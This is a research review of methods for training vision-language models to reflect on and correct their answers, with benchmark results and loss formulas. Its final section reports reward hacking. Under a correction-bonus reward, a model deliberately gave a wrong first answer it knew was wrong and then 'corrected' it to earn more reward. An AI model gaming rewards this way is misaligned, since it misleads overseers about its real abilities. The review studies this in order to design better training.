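The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-4o. Its published average of 70.6% leaves out MiniWob, where it scored 98.5%. On the shared tasks, Qwen-VL with R3V was about 10 points behind GPT-4o, compared with 6 in the published averages.

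These scores are for single answers that the model did not review. They suggest that training a model to correct and select solutions improves its first answers, but this improvement is not self-correction.

### Which exercises helped

Cheng and colleagues retrained Qwen-VL with parts of R3V removed. Its average over the six tasks fell from 64.37% to 62.50% without self-refine and to 60.78% without self-select. They also replaced the repeated rounds with a single large batch, for example by sampling twelve solutions at once instead of three in each of four rounds. The average was then 60.64%. Much of the gain therefore depended on a better model generating each new batch.

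STaR, which includes neither self-refine nor self-select training, scored 59.28%. Imitation plus self-refine scored 1.5 points higher, and imitation plus self-select scored 3.2 points higher than STaR. Practice in choosing an answer therefore seems to have helped more than practice in correcting a solution. On M³CoT, imitation plus self-refine scored 50.7%, barely above STaR's 50.5%.

Each exercise also gives the model more training examples, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. The researchers did not compare R3V with a version trained on the same number of extra examples of ordinary correct solutions. They also report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

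### Choosing an answer at test time

The trained model can also use self-select on new questions. It writes several solutions, then takes them as input together with the image and gives a final answer. With three solutions, self-select was more accurate than both a single answer and majority voting on every task. On TabMWP and CLEVR-Math, it remained more accurate than voting as the number of solutions grew, although its accuracy eventually levelled off.

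Training is a likely reason selection did better here than in Wu and colleagues' tests. Some of the self-select examples contain two wrong candidates and one right one, which trains the model to go against the majority when necessary. Voting is also at a disadvantage with only three solutions, because no answer wins when all three differ.

Selection also helped on tests outside the training tasks. For these, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-VL further on R3V solutions pooled from the original tasks. On MMMU, a test of university-level subjects, accuracy rose from 30.44% to 35.63% after this training, and to 38.48% with selection among three solutions. Selection added less on VCR, a test of commonsense reasoning about scenes (50.23% to 51.78%), and on MathVista (35.10% to 35.80%). The gains from selection are relative to a single answer, and voting over the same three solutions might have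 produced some of them.

The researchers also applied R3V to a newer model, Qwen2-VL, without distillation from GPT-4o. On GeoQA, it scored 17.11% with a chain-of-thought prompt before training, 51.72% after R3V and 57.96% with selection. The starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to settle on an option, and part of the 35-point rise may come from learning to do so. Cheng and colleagues give no STaR or bare-answer result for this model. Selection raised the number of correct answers by about 47 out of 754 test problems, and this gain is more informative because the same trained model produced both scores.

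Even so, selection is a limited form of self-correction, since the model does not revise any of the solutions. It gives only an answer, with no critique to show which error it detected, if any. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the researchers did not repeat the selection step without the image, so the model may be comparing the solutions' text without checking it against the image.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

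R3V treats a solution as good if its final answer is right. Cheng and colleagues checked the reasoning in 100 such solutions by Qwen-VL from each task by hand. The share with fully correct reasoning ranged from 8% to 70% across tasks, so even on the best task, about three in ten of the solutions the model learned to imitate contained an error. Solutions to text-only logic and maths problems contained errors much less often.

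In one GeoQA solution, Qwen-VL reached the right answer by contradicting the problem. The problem gives an angle of 40 degrees between a chord and a radius, and the right answer is 50 degrees. Qwen-VL claimed that the same angle was 90 degrees, subtracted 40 and got 50. In another example, about a map of water depth, the solution first claims that darker colours mean shallower water, then picks a point because its colour is light. The researchers use that solution as the right candidate in their illustration of self-select. A careful reader could find both contradictions in the text alone.

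Later work describes the same problem. *ViFP* (2025) calls a right answer with wrong reasoning a "false positive". In its example, a VLM reasoned twice from the sun, a building and its shadows, but concluded once that it was afternoon and once that it was noon. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports only a weak link between the accuracy of a VLM's answer and whether its reasoning matches the image. A chain of thought can also describe an image correctly and still end in a wrong answer.

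Zelikman and colleagues warned about this in their work on text. A model that guesses on a five-option question is right about 20% of the time, however bad its reasoning, and they saw no good way to filter out bad reasoning on tasks where guessing often succeeds. They also found that more varied sampling produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. R3V needs some variety because it uses both right and wrong solutions to the same question.

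Cheng and colleagues use their hand check to explain why DPO helped so little. Adding DPO to STaR raised LLaVA-1.5's average only from 55.81% to 55.90%, compared with 59.03% for R3V. Each DPO pair set a solution with a right answer against one with a wrong answer, but if both solutions are faulty, the right answer is a poor guide to which has the better reasoning. They argue that R3V avoids encouraging faulty solutions because the model learns to choose an answer by elimination. But that applies only to self-select, which trains the model to give an answer without a solution. Imitation and self-refine still train it to write any solution that reaches the right answer, including faulty ones.

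Later results with DPO conflict. In *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a version of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the preferred solution. After one round, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 63.1% with this method and 57.9% with R3V. The whole lead came from two sets of questions about medical images, while R3V was half a point ahead on geometry. In *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026) replaced SFT with DPO in their own method, and accuracy on language questions fell from 64.9% to 50.7%. DPO can therefore work despite noisy reasoning, and the added imitation may explain why the results differ.

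### Replications on newer models

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of R3V with ReST-EM, which trains only on correct solutions, best isolates the effect of R3V's two extra exercises. They sampled ten solutions per question for both methods. After three rounds on the medical and geometry questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 61.2% with R3V and 62.6% with ReST-EM. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 66.8% with R3V and 66.3% with ReST-EM. R3V used about 18,700 training examples in the last round, compared with 10,700 for ReST-EM, so the exercises added training without a consistent gain.

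The number of rounds also affects the result. After two rounds, R3V led ReST-EM by 2.5 points on the smaller model, but it lost two points in the third while ReST-EM kept improving. STaR, which used only one solution per question, finished behind R3V on both models.

In two papers, Sharma and colleagues compare R3V with STaR and training on answers alone, using subjects from M³CoT and leaving out the distillation from GPT-4o. The averages below cover four subjects for the first and third models and two for the others.

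| Model (average accuracy, %) | Bare answers | STaR | R3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.8 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 60.6 | 64.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.8 | 81.1 | 77.7 |

R3V beat the answer-only baseline on both LLaVA models but on neither Qwen model, and its average score never exceeded STaR's. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it barely improved on the original model, which scored 77.4% when answering directly. Stronger models may have less to gain from learning to reason aloud. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image and reason before answering lowered its accuracy on commonsense questions from 77.8% to 54.7%, so training had to recover that loss before it could improve on direct answers.

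These comparisons also have weaknesses. Both teams were promoting a rival method, and the missing distillation may have hurt R3V. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported 46.0% for R3V with LLaVA-1.5-7B on language questions, but in 2026 they reported 50.2% with different training settings. A gap of that size could reverse several of the rankings. All the replications used small models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

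The evidence on unfamiliar questions is mixed too. Zhong and colleagues found that one round of R3V lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on all four of their transfer tests. After training on geometry, for example, its score on the maths test MathVerse fell from 17.1% to 12.3%. ReST-EM also lowered accuracy on all four, so R3V's extra exercises cannot be the only cause. In Sharma and colleagues' 2026 experiments, however, accuracy on MMMU's science questions rose from 28.4% to 33.8%. Cheng and colleagues had pooled solutions from several tasks, which may have kept their model from overfitting to one kind of question.

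### Filters that check more than the answer

Newer methods try to remove solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning before training. Zhong and colleagues measure how much of the model's attention goes to the image rather than the prompt's text while it writes a solution, and discard solutions with unusually low scores. Their method also reuses the sound opening steps of failed solutions, because ten attempts produced no correct solution for more than 40% of the questions in their geometry set. After three rounds, it averaged 65.9% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 68.9% on the larger one, ahead of R3V by 4.7 and 2.1 points. However, attention is only an indirect sign of sound reasoning, since a model can attend to a bar in a chart and still misread its height.

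In their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues instead had the model answer a question and, if it was correct, explain why each of the other options was wrong. Adding these explanations to the training data raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 48.3% to 55.9% on language questions and from 64.6% to 67.2% on commonsense questions. The model saw the right answer while writing the explanations, and nothing checked whether they were true.

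Their 2026 method adds such a check, but for descriptions of the image. The model first writes a caption, then reasons and answers. One outside tool scores how well the caption matches the image, and another reads any printed text in the image so that a program can compare it with the caption. In the first stage of training, the method keeps a solution only if the caption passes and the answer is right.

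An experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B isolated the effect of the filter by keeping the solution format the same. With filtering by answer alone, the model scored 49.8% on language questions and 62.4% on commonsense questions. Adding the caption check raised these scores to 60.7% and 69.5%, so much of the damage from answer-only filtering may come from misread images. The caption check still does not check the later reasoning, and a general score for how well a caption matches an image might not reveal that the model has read a bar at 60 as 50.

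## Training on human ratings of reflection: the EVLM experiments

R3V uses known answers to sort good solutions from bad ones, but some tasks have no single right answer. Suppose a user gives an image editor a photograph of a man and a Van Gogh self-portrait, and types only "Give Style". Several edits would be reasonable, and a program can't look up which one the user wants. In *EVLM*, Khalid, Iqbal and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM for this kind of task on chains of thought that include a reflection step, using people's ratings instead of known answers. In November 2025, a revised version by Khalid, Munir and colleagues added a reward for the reflection itself.

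### From a vague request to an editing instruction

EVLM takes an original image or video and a reference, which can be an image, a video, text or a mixture, and writes a short instruction for a separate program that does the editing. This editor is usually InstructPix2Pix, an image generator that changes a picture according to a written instruction. EVLM also names the object to change so that another tool can outline it.

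In one example, the request is "An Einstein Face!" and the reference combines a picture of a moustache with the words "Green Jacket". The model has to connect the moustache with Einstein, read the words as a request for clothing, and apply both to the original image. A suitable instruction might be "Give him Einstein's face and moustache, and a green jacket". Khalid and colleagues gave the task to GPT-4o, which directed the image generator DALL-E 3, and several attempts failed to produce the intended picture. Either model could have caused the failures, since an image generator can fail to follow a good instruction.

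In this task, a model may see every object correctly and still misjudge what the user wants done with them. Its errors therefore often differ from misreading a bar in a chart, and reflection mostly means reconsidering the purpose of the request.

### Reflections written by GPT-4o

The training set, REFLECTIVE-EDIT, has about 30,000 examples. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a response in four parts: its thinking, an intermediate instruction, a reflection on that instruction, and a final output. Human annotators then labelled the response "desired" or "not desired".

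One example pairs a photograph of a person on some stairs with a painting of a person among sunflowers. GPT-4o's intermediate instruction was to put the person in a blue suit and surround him with sunflowers. Its reflection was that the edit should change the style of the whole image instead of adding objects, and its final output was "Edit the image into a Van Gogh style". The annotators marked this response as desired.

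GPT-4o may have been given the answer before it wrote this apparent self-correction. In the 2024 illustration of this example, the prompt ends with the line "Answer: Turn the image into a Van Gogh style Painting." If the other prompts had the same form, GPT-4o could have written a plausible mistake and then corrected it towards the given answer without detecting that its draft was wrong. STaR's hints carry a similar risk.

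The label also applies to the whole response. Annotators could label a response "desired" if it had a good first draft and an empty reflection, or if its reflection fixed a bad draft. The model can therefore learn from the ratings which responses people like, but not which reflections improved an instruction.

In the 2024 version, Khalid and colleagues removed the intermediate instruction before training and kept only the thinking, reflection and output. A model trained on these examples learns to write a reflection without a draft to reflect on. The reward in the revised version compares the reflection with the intermediate instruction, so it needs both.

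### What the training objective rewards

Training began with SFT, which taught the model to write its reasoning before the instruction. Khalid and colleagues then used KTO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues named this method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization in *KTO* (2024). The first EVLM paper calls it "KL-Divergence Target Optimization" and presents it as a way to avoid binary labels, although the labels "desired" and "not desired" are binary.

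Let V be the images, u the request and y a response. KTO compares the probability that the model in training gives to y with the probability from a fixed reference model, normally the same model after SFT:

s = log [ρ(y | u, V) / ρ_ref(y | u, V)]

If s is positive, training has made the response more likely. A baseline, η₀, estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference in general. The loss for each response is then

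- α_P [1 − σ(γ(s − η₀))] if the response is desired
- α_N [1 − σ(γ(η₀ − s))] if it is not desired

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, γ sets how sharply the loss changes with s, and α_P and α_N weight desired and undesired responses. With γ = 0.2, both weights equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, a response whose probability has not changed has a loss of 0.5 under either label. If training has made the response about 148 times more likely, s is 5 and the loss is 0.27 if the response is desired and 0.73 if it is undesired. Training lowers the loss, so it makes desired responses more likely and undesired ones less likely.

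The revised version calls its objective RKTO. It adds a reflection reward, with a weight of λ = 0.2, that has three terms:

R = 0.5 × similarity to the preferred output + 0.2 × brevity + 0.3 × closeness between the intermediate and reflection parts

The first term moves the model towards the instruction people preferred. The second discourages long reflections, which could lengthen the response without improving it. The third presumably keeps the reflection on the subject of the draft.

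But the third term also rewards a reflection for staying close to the draft it reviews, which may discourage the model from changing its answer. In the sunflower example, the useful reflection drops the blue suit and the flowers. If this lowers closeness from 0.9 to 0.4, the reward falls by 0.15, and similarity to the preferred output must rise by more than 0.3 to outweigh the loss. A reflection that approves a correct draft scores well on both terms. The closeness term could therefore lower the fix rate as well as the break rate.

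The first term has the largest weight, so the reward can still favour a good revision. A reflection can disagree with a draft in very similar words, for example by repeating the instruction and objecting to one detail. The third term discourages correction more if useful reflections often have to differ greatly from the draft. All three terms assess the text without checking whether the reflection is true of the images.

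### Results on the editing benchmark

In the revised version, EVLM averages 95.1% on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 63.5% for the best baseline. The 2024 figures were similar, at 95.4% for EVLM and 64.8% for Llama 3.2, a much larger model with 90 billion parameters.

According to the first version, four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B) judged whether EVLM's instruction had the same meaning as a reference instruction for each of 3,000 test items. The score is the share of yes answers. GPT-4o showed little sign of favouring EVLM, although it had written the training responses and judges can favour output that resembles their own. It scored EVLM 1.1 points above the average of the other three judges, but the gap was larger for Llama 3.2, at 1.9 points.

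A larger problem is that the score measures agreement with one reference instruction, on a task Khalid and colleagues describe as subjective. In another of their examples, the request is "Change color" and the image shows a pink rose and a glove. EVLM's answer was to turn the rose red, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have changed the glove instead. If the reference instruction mentions the rose, a baseline that answers with the glove scores zero.

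EVLM was trained on about 30,000 examples showing which options are preferred in the dataset, while the baselines had no such training. With only 5,000 examples, EVLM scored 59.1%, below the best baseline, so learning to write reflections was evidently not enough by itself. With 30,000, it scored 94.1%. This rise is consistent with EVLM gradually learning the dataset's conventions, although it may also have learned to reason better about references.

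An ablation in the 2024 version gives a better idea of how much the reasoning contributed. EVLM trained on direct responses, without reasoning, scored 87.3%, or 88.1% when the test prompt asked for a chain of thought. SFT on the reasoning examples reached 92.2% with the same kind of prompt, and KTO raised this to 95.4%. So EVLM had most of its lead over Llama 3.2 without any training in reflection. Training on reasoning examples instead of direct responses added about four points, but those examples introduced thinking and reflection together, so the ablation does not show how much reflection contributed.

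The revised version reports a much larger benefit from reflection. According to its text, removing the reflection reward lowers the score from 94.1% to 85.3%. A separate test of different values of λ gives 88.0% when λ is zero, which should also remove the reward, and plain KTO scores 75.1%. The reward therefore adds 8.8, 6.1 or 19 points, depending on the comparison. The 75.1% is especially hard to reconcile with the first version, where KTO without a reflection reward scored 95.4%. The data, the test or the training settings may have changed between versions. One results table in the revision still contains a note to "replace with final numbers", so the exact figures deserve little weight.

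The other settings mattered less. In the 2024 version, accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 95.4% as the ratio of α_P to α_N varied from 0.5 to 2, and was highest when desired and undesired responses had equal weight. Accuracy ranged from 93.0% to 95.4% as γ varied from 0.05 to 0.5, and was highest at 0.2. Khalid and colleagues made these comparisons on the benchmark itself and reported the best score as their main result, so that result may be slightly inflated.

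None of these experiments measures how many errors the reflection step caught or introduced. The four-part format would make this easy, since judges could score the intermediate instruction and the final output separately to get the fix and break rates. Without those rates, a model could score 95% without correcting anything, if it wrote the right instruction in its first draft and then approved it every time.

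### Results on general benchmarks

If training on reflection had improved the model's reasoning in general, EVLM should beat its base model on ordinary questions about images. It roughly matches it:

| Benchmark (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B | EVLM |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 | 82.8 |
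| AI2D (science diagrams) | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 94.5 | 93.1 |

On MathVista's 1,000 questions, a lead of 0.9 points is nine questions. The base model's scores are identical to those its developers published in *Qwen2-VL* (2024), so Khalid and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the model again. If so, a difference of a point could come from the prompt or the scoring.

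EVLM's base model is uncertain. The text of the revised paper names Qwen2-VL-7B, but one of its tables names Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and stronger model. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model scores 58.6% on MMMU and 68.2% on MathVista. If EVLM started from it, training lowered its scores by 5.6 points on MMMU and 9.1 on MathVista. Qwen2-VL is more likely, because the first version of the EVLM paper appeared two months before the Qwen2.5-VL report and has the same scores on MMMU, MathVista and DocVQA as the revision. In that case, training did little harm to the model's general abilities but did not improve them.

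### Judging the edited image

EVLM reflects before any editing, and its reward compares instructions, not the edited images. The first version does show edited images that look better than those from InstructPix2Pix alone, but EVLM supplied both a clearer instruction and the name of the object to outline, so the outline may account for part of the improvement.

Later systems use the resulting images in training. *MIRA* (2025), which also rewrites ambiguous requests, derives its rewards from an image editor and a model that scores edits. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that nobody can know whether a revision helps until the model has drawn it. Its method trains one model to write reflections and redraw the image, and rewards the whole sequence. It scored 12 points higher than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GenEval, which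 tests whether images match their prompts.

*ReasonEdit* (2025) reports that VLMs often hallucinated when they received the reference image and the edited result together. Describing the intended image first and then assessing the result separately worked better. *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* introduces a benchmark of 670 cases that tests whether a model can detect a mismatch between image and prompt, explain it and propose a revision. Systems that noticed a mismatch often failed to give a usable instruction for fixing it.

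In *Is This Edit Correct?*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reviewing a finished edit. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare the edited image with the original and the request, then write a new instruction for a second edit. Their benchmark has 1,000 requests with unstated requirements. For example, a request to show that a man has finished shaving means removing both the foam and the stubble. Another VLM judged whether each edit met these requirements.

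| Editor (edits that passed, before → after review, %) | Physical | Environmental | Cultural | Causal | Referential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 21.0 → 21.0 | 12.8 → 13.8 | 3.3 → 6.1 | 13.0 → 17.5 | 50.0 → 45.6 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 20.1 → 22.0 | 14.8 → 14.8 | 7.8 → 8.3 | 15.0 → 16.0 | 50.5 → 48.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 15.4 → 14.0 | 4.4 → 6.9 | 2.8 → 4.4 | 7.5 → 10.0 | 35.3 → 36.8 |

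Averaged over the five categories, the gains are only 0.8, 0.3 and 1.3 points. The two stronger editors' scores fell only on referential requests, which test whether the editor changes the right object. They had passed about half of these at first, far more than in any other category, so a second edit had more good results to spoil. In each case, a different editor made the second edit. The stronger Qwen-Image-Edit revised the output of FLUX.1 Kontext, the weakest of the three, which may explain why FLUX.1 Kontext gained the most.

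## Training models to correct errors directly

R3V and EVLM both include correction or reflection in training, but neither study reports how well the trained model revises its own answers. Self-Correction Learning, Sherlock, Octopus and VRRL come closer to training that skill. Each trains the model on the difference between a worse and a better answer to the same question. The trained models have only 3 to 13 billion parameters.

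### Self-Correction Learning

He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, first tested prompting without training. They gave three open-weight VLMs multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then had the models review each answer once. One review prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer. Three others directed it to the image, for example by asking whether it had missed any details.

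Accuracy fell in 70 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The prompt about missed details did best overall, but it still lowered MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 from 61.7% to 48.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and to 42.6% after two more rounds. Some of the largest losses probably reflect misunderstood prompts as well as bad judgement. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 50.5% to 17.8% on RealWorldQA when asked whether it had understood the context of the scene, possibly because it often answered that question without choosing an option.

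On ScienceQA, two of the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Both started above 75% accuracy, so they had more than three right answers for every wrong one. This could therefore happen even if they corrected a larger percentage of their wrong answers than the percentage of right answers they changed to wrong.

He and colleagues then used these changes as training data. Each model answered 26,981 questions with known answers and reviewed its responses, and they kept the cases where the review turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The right answer became the preferred response and the wrong one the disfavoured response, regardless of which came first. The number of pairs ranged from 738 for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 4,797 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

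The models trained on these pairs with DPO. Let s(y) be the same log-ratio as in KTO, which is positive if training has made the response y more likely. For a right response y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)])

The loss falls as training makes the right response more likely relative to the wrong one, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to that difference.

The training input includes neither the earlier answer nor the review prompt, so the model learns which answer to give first but gets no practice in revising. He et al. intended this, because they regard better first answers as the proper goal of self-correction. But some preferred responses begin by saying that the model has reviewed its previous answer, so training also encourages it to describe a review that never took place.

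The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. SFT here means training on the preferred responses alone.

| Model (average accuracy of first answers, %) | Before training | SFT | Self-Correction Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.8 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-7B | 64.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

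The gains are small but consistent, at 1.2 to 1.9 points over the untrained models. Most of the gain comes from imitating right answers, since the wrong answers in the pairs add only 0.2 to 0.7 points over SFT. Five of the eight benchmarks also supplied training questions, but all four models improved on the other three by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

He and colleagues describe the method as learning without external feedback, but the answer key determines which response in each pair the model is trained to prefer. They also tested SIMA, in which the model itself judges which of two responses is better. SIMA left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average almost unchanged at 50.7%. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer key, but it provides no evidence that the model could have chosen the better responses itself.

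It's also unclear whether the review step was necessary. The researchers could have produced pairs of right and wrong answers by sampling two answers to each question and sorting them with the same answer key, but they did not test this. They also did not ask the trained models to review their answers, so the experiment does not measure any gain from correction.

### Sherlock

Ding and Zhang designed Sherlock after finding that VLMs trained to reason gained nothing from reviewing their answers. They started from the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision and 20,000 examples from the LLaVA-CoT training set. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a summary of the task, a caption for the image, the reasoning and a conclusion.

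The first stage uses SFT. Ding and Zhang trained a preliminary model on half of the examples and had it answer the questions in the other half. They then trained Llama to produce GPT-4o's response in two exercises, one with only the question as input and one that also included the preliminary model's response. These resemble R3V's imitation and self-refine exercises. But R3V uses only drafts with wrong answers, whereas Ding and Zhang assumed, without checking, that the preliminary model's responses were worse than GPT-4o's. Some of these drafts presumably had the right answer, which would give Llama practice in keeping it.

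#### Preference training on damaged endings

A response can start correctly and go wrong later, and training a model to replace the whole response may teach it to rewrite correct steps. The second stage therefore compares only the endings of responses. Ding and Zhang cut each GPT-4o response at a random point, added noise to the image and had the model write the rest. In the bar chart example, the model might keep a correct summary of the task but misread the blurred 2019 bar as 40. Training then treats the original ending as preferred and the new one as rejected.

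The loss rewards revisions that turn a bad ending into a good one or keep a good ending, and penalises those that spoil a good ending or repeat a bad one. Unlike R3V's self-refine exercise, this training is meant to lower the break rate as well as raise the fix rate. Ding and Zhang add an ordinary DPO loss to improve first answers.

The noise makes it useful to re-examine the image, because the clear version can reveal mistakes the model made on the noisy one. However, these mistakes may be easier to correct than those a model makes when the image is already clear.

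The pairs also differ in quality. An ending written from an early cut and a very noisy image is likely to be much worse than the original, while a late cut changes little. Ding and Zhang vary β to allow for this. With a cut at part i of n and a noise level ε between 0 and 1,

β = 1 / (4[0.5 + (i/n)^(0.5 + ε/2)])

For a four-part response, β is 0.33 with the earliest cut and the strongest noise, and 0.17 with the latest cut. The loss sets a fixed target for β multiplied by the change in log-probabilities, so doubling β halves the change needed to reach the target. The model therefore adjusts less for pairs with a wide quality gap than for pairs with a narrow one.

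The model never has to locate a fault, although Ding and Zhang describe the method as revising only the faulty part. The cut is random during training, and at test time the model writes a complete new response.

#### Rounds without labels

The third stage needs no known answers. In each of two rounds, the model answers 5,000 new questions and revises each response three times in succession. If all three revisions reach the same answer, the last revision becomes the preferred response. The rejected response combines the start of the first attempt with an ending the model writes from a noisy image.

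Revisions can agree on a wrong answer. In one of Ding and Zhang's examples, the model has to identify the colour of white text on a slide. It first answers grey, repeats grey in two revisions and changes to white in the third. The filter would discard this case because the revisions disagree, but if the third had also been grey, the wrong answer would have become the preferred one.

#### How much the correction adds

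Ding and Zhang tested the model on eight benchmarks. "After correction" means after three rounds of revision.

| Model | Annotated examples | First answer (average score) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | – | 58.7 | – |
| LLaVA-CoT | 100,000 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-CoT, retrained on less data | 20,000 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| Sherlock after preference training | 20,000 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
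| Sherlock after one round without labels | 20,000 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Sherlock after two rounds without labels | 20,000 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Correction adds 1.3 points to the final model's score. Its share of the total improvement depends on the baseline. Sherlock's first answers score 5.4 points higher than the original Llama's and 2.1 points higher than those of LLaVA-CoT trained on the same amount of data, so most of the improvement over either model comes from better first answers. Compared with the full LLaVA-CoT, which used five times as many annotated examples, better first answers account for 0.9 points of the improvement and correction for 1.3.

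The rounds without labels also mainly improved first answers, by 0.9 points. The gain from correction barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

Majority voting over eight responses scored 65.1, only 0.3 points below three rounds of correction. Most of that gap comes from one benchmark, HallusionBench, which tests whether models are misled by illusions and altered images. But correction took about half as long, because it needs only four responses. Voting over four responses would have been a more even comparison.

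Training also made the model more sensitive to the quality of outside critiques. With critiques from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its score rose from 64.1 to 64.9, but those from two weaker critics lowered it to 62.9 and 63.2. Before Sherlock's training, the choice of critic had made little difference to the models Ding and Zhang tested.

Another experiment used an external verifier, MM-Verify, to decide when to stop revising. The verifier checked each response to MathVista's 1,000 questions, and the model revised those marked wrong, using the verifier's critique, and kept the rest. Accuracy was 52.0% for first answers, 54.0% after three compulsory rounds and 55.9% with the verifier. Computing time fell from 13.2 to 8.7 GPU hours. The verifier can protect right answers from revision, much as the yes/no check did in the object-naming test, but it is a separate model, so the extra 1.9 points are not intrinsic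 self-correction.

Ding and Zhang don't report how many wrong answers the model fixed or how many correct ones it broke, so it could have broken many despite the two-point rise on MathVista, a net gain of 20 questions.

### Rollout augmentation

Sherlock needs a set of written solutions to start from. Reinforcement learning can instead use any question with a checkable answer, but it can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* that successful corrections were too rare for reinforcement learning to work well.

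Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, answered 79.8% of questions correctly. Adding "Wait" to the end of its responses and letting it continue changed 0.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong, so the model fixed about 1.5% of its initial errors. Adding "Alternatively" instead fixed none and made 0.3% of all answers wrong that had been right. Reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged correction raised the share of successful corrections, but that share stayed below 1%.

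If fewer than 1% of responses contain a successful correction, a typical GRPO group of eight responses has none, so the model gets no signal that correcting an error is better than repeating it.

Ding and colleagues solved this with Octopus, a method that assembles corrections from responses the model has already written. Each response contains a first attempt, a marker and a second attempt. Either attempt can be right or wrong, so a program can join the first attempt from one response to the second attempt from another.

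Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question. In five, both attempts are right, and in three, both are wrong. None of them contains a correction. But the eight first attempts and eight second attempts can form 64 pairs:

- 15 go from wrong to right
- 15 go from right to wrong
- 25 are right both times
- 9 are wrong both times

Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight of the new pairs, chosen so that half of the sixteen end in a right answer. It takes wrong-to-right pairs first. In this example, it would add three of those and five pairs that end in a wrong answer. Joining existing text takes almost no time, whereas generating responses is one of the slowest parts of reinforcement learning.

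Before this, the model needs to learn the two-attempt format, so the researchers used SFT on 10,000 examples. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct generated the first attempt in each example, and a larger model generated the second. The larger model was given the right answer, so these examples carry the same risk as STaR's hints.

In Octopus's joined pairs, the second attempt was not written in response to the first. No critique comes between them, and the prompt tells the model to start again from scratch. Octopus may therefore teach a model to make a good second attempt more than to find the errors in the first.

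The published examples suggest that the model sometimes does use its earlier attempt. In one example, the model had to count the years on a line chart with values over 4%. It read the value for 2010 as 4.1% but left that year out, then repeated the mistake in an immediate recount. The second attempt included 2010 and stated that the first had missed it. This error was detectable from the text because the model had already read the number correctly. In another example, the model first reported a 1-yard line on a football field, then listed the visible numbers again and gave the right answer, 30.

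### The incentive to err first

Researchers who generate more corrections must still decide how to reward them. Ding and colleagues initially rewarded only the final answer. The model's first and second attempts remained about equally accurate throughout training, because a model can earn this reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer.

They then tried a reward that gives extra credit for correction, taken from an earlier method called SRPO:

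| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

This creates an incentive to get the first attempt wrong. Let q be the probability that the second attempt is right. The expected reward is q after a wrong first answer and 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25 after a right one. As long as the first answer does not affect q, the expected reward is always 0.25 higher when that answer is wrong.

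After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit this. In one geometry problem, it worked out that a line was 10 units long and stated that the right option was B. It then gave D as its first answer, solved the problem again and answered B, which earned the full reward. Its accuracy before and after the marker would have looked like successful self-correction, but it had known the answer all along. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse. (Deliberate early errors also appear in the audit of box refinement.)

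Ding and colleagues kept the reward but changed which parts of a response the model learns from. In the first stage, the model learns only from the second attempt, so a successful correction cannot reinforce the wrong answer before it. A separate penalty keeps first attempts close to the starting model's. In the second stage, the model also learns from first attempts, but only in responses where both attempts are right or both are wrong.

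The balanced groups also help keep training from discouraging correct first answers. At least half of the sixteen responses in each group end in a wrong answer and earn zero or less for accuracy, so the group's average is at most 0.5. A response that is right both times earns 0.75, which is always above average. In a group full of successful corrections, the same response could fall below average.

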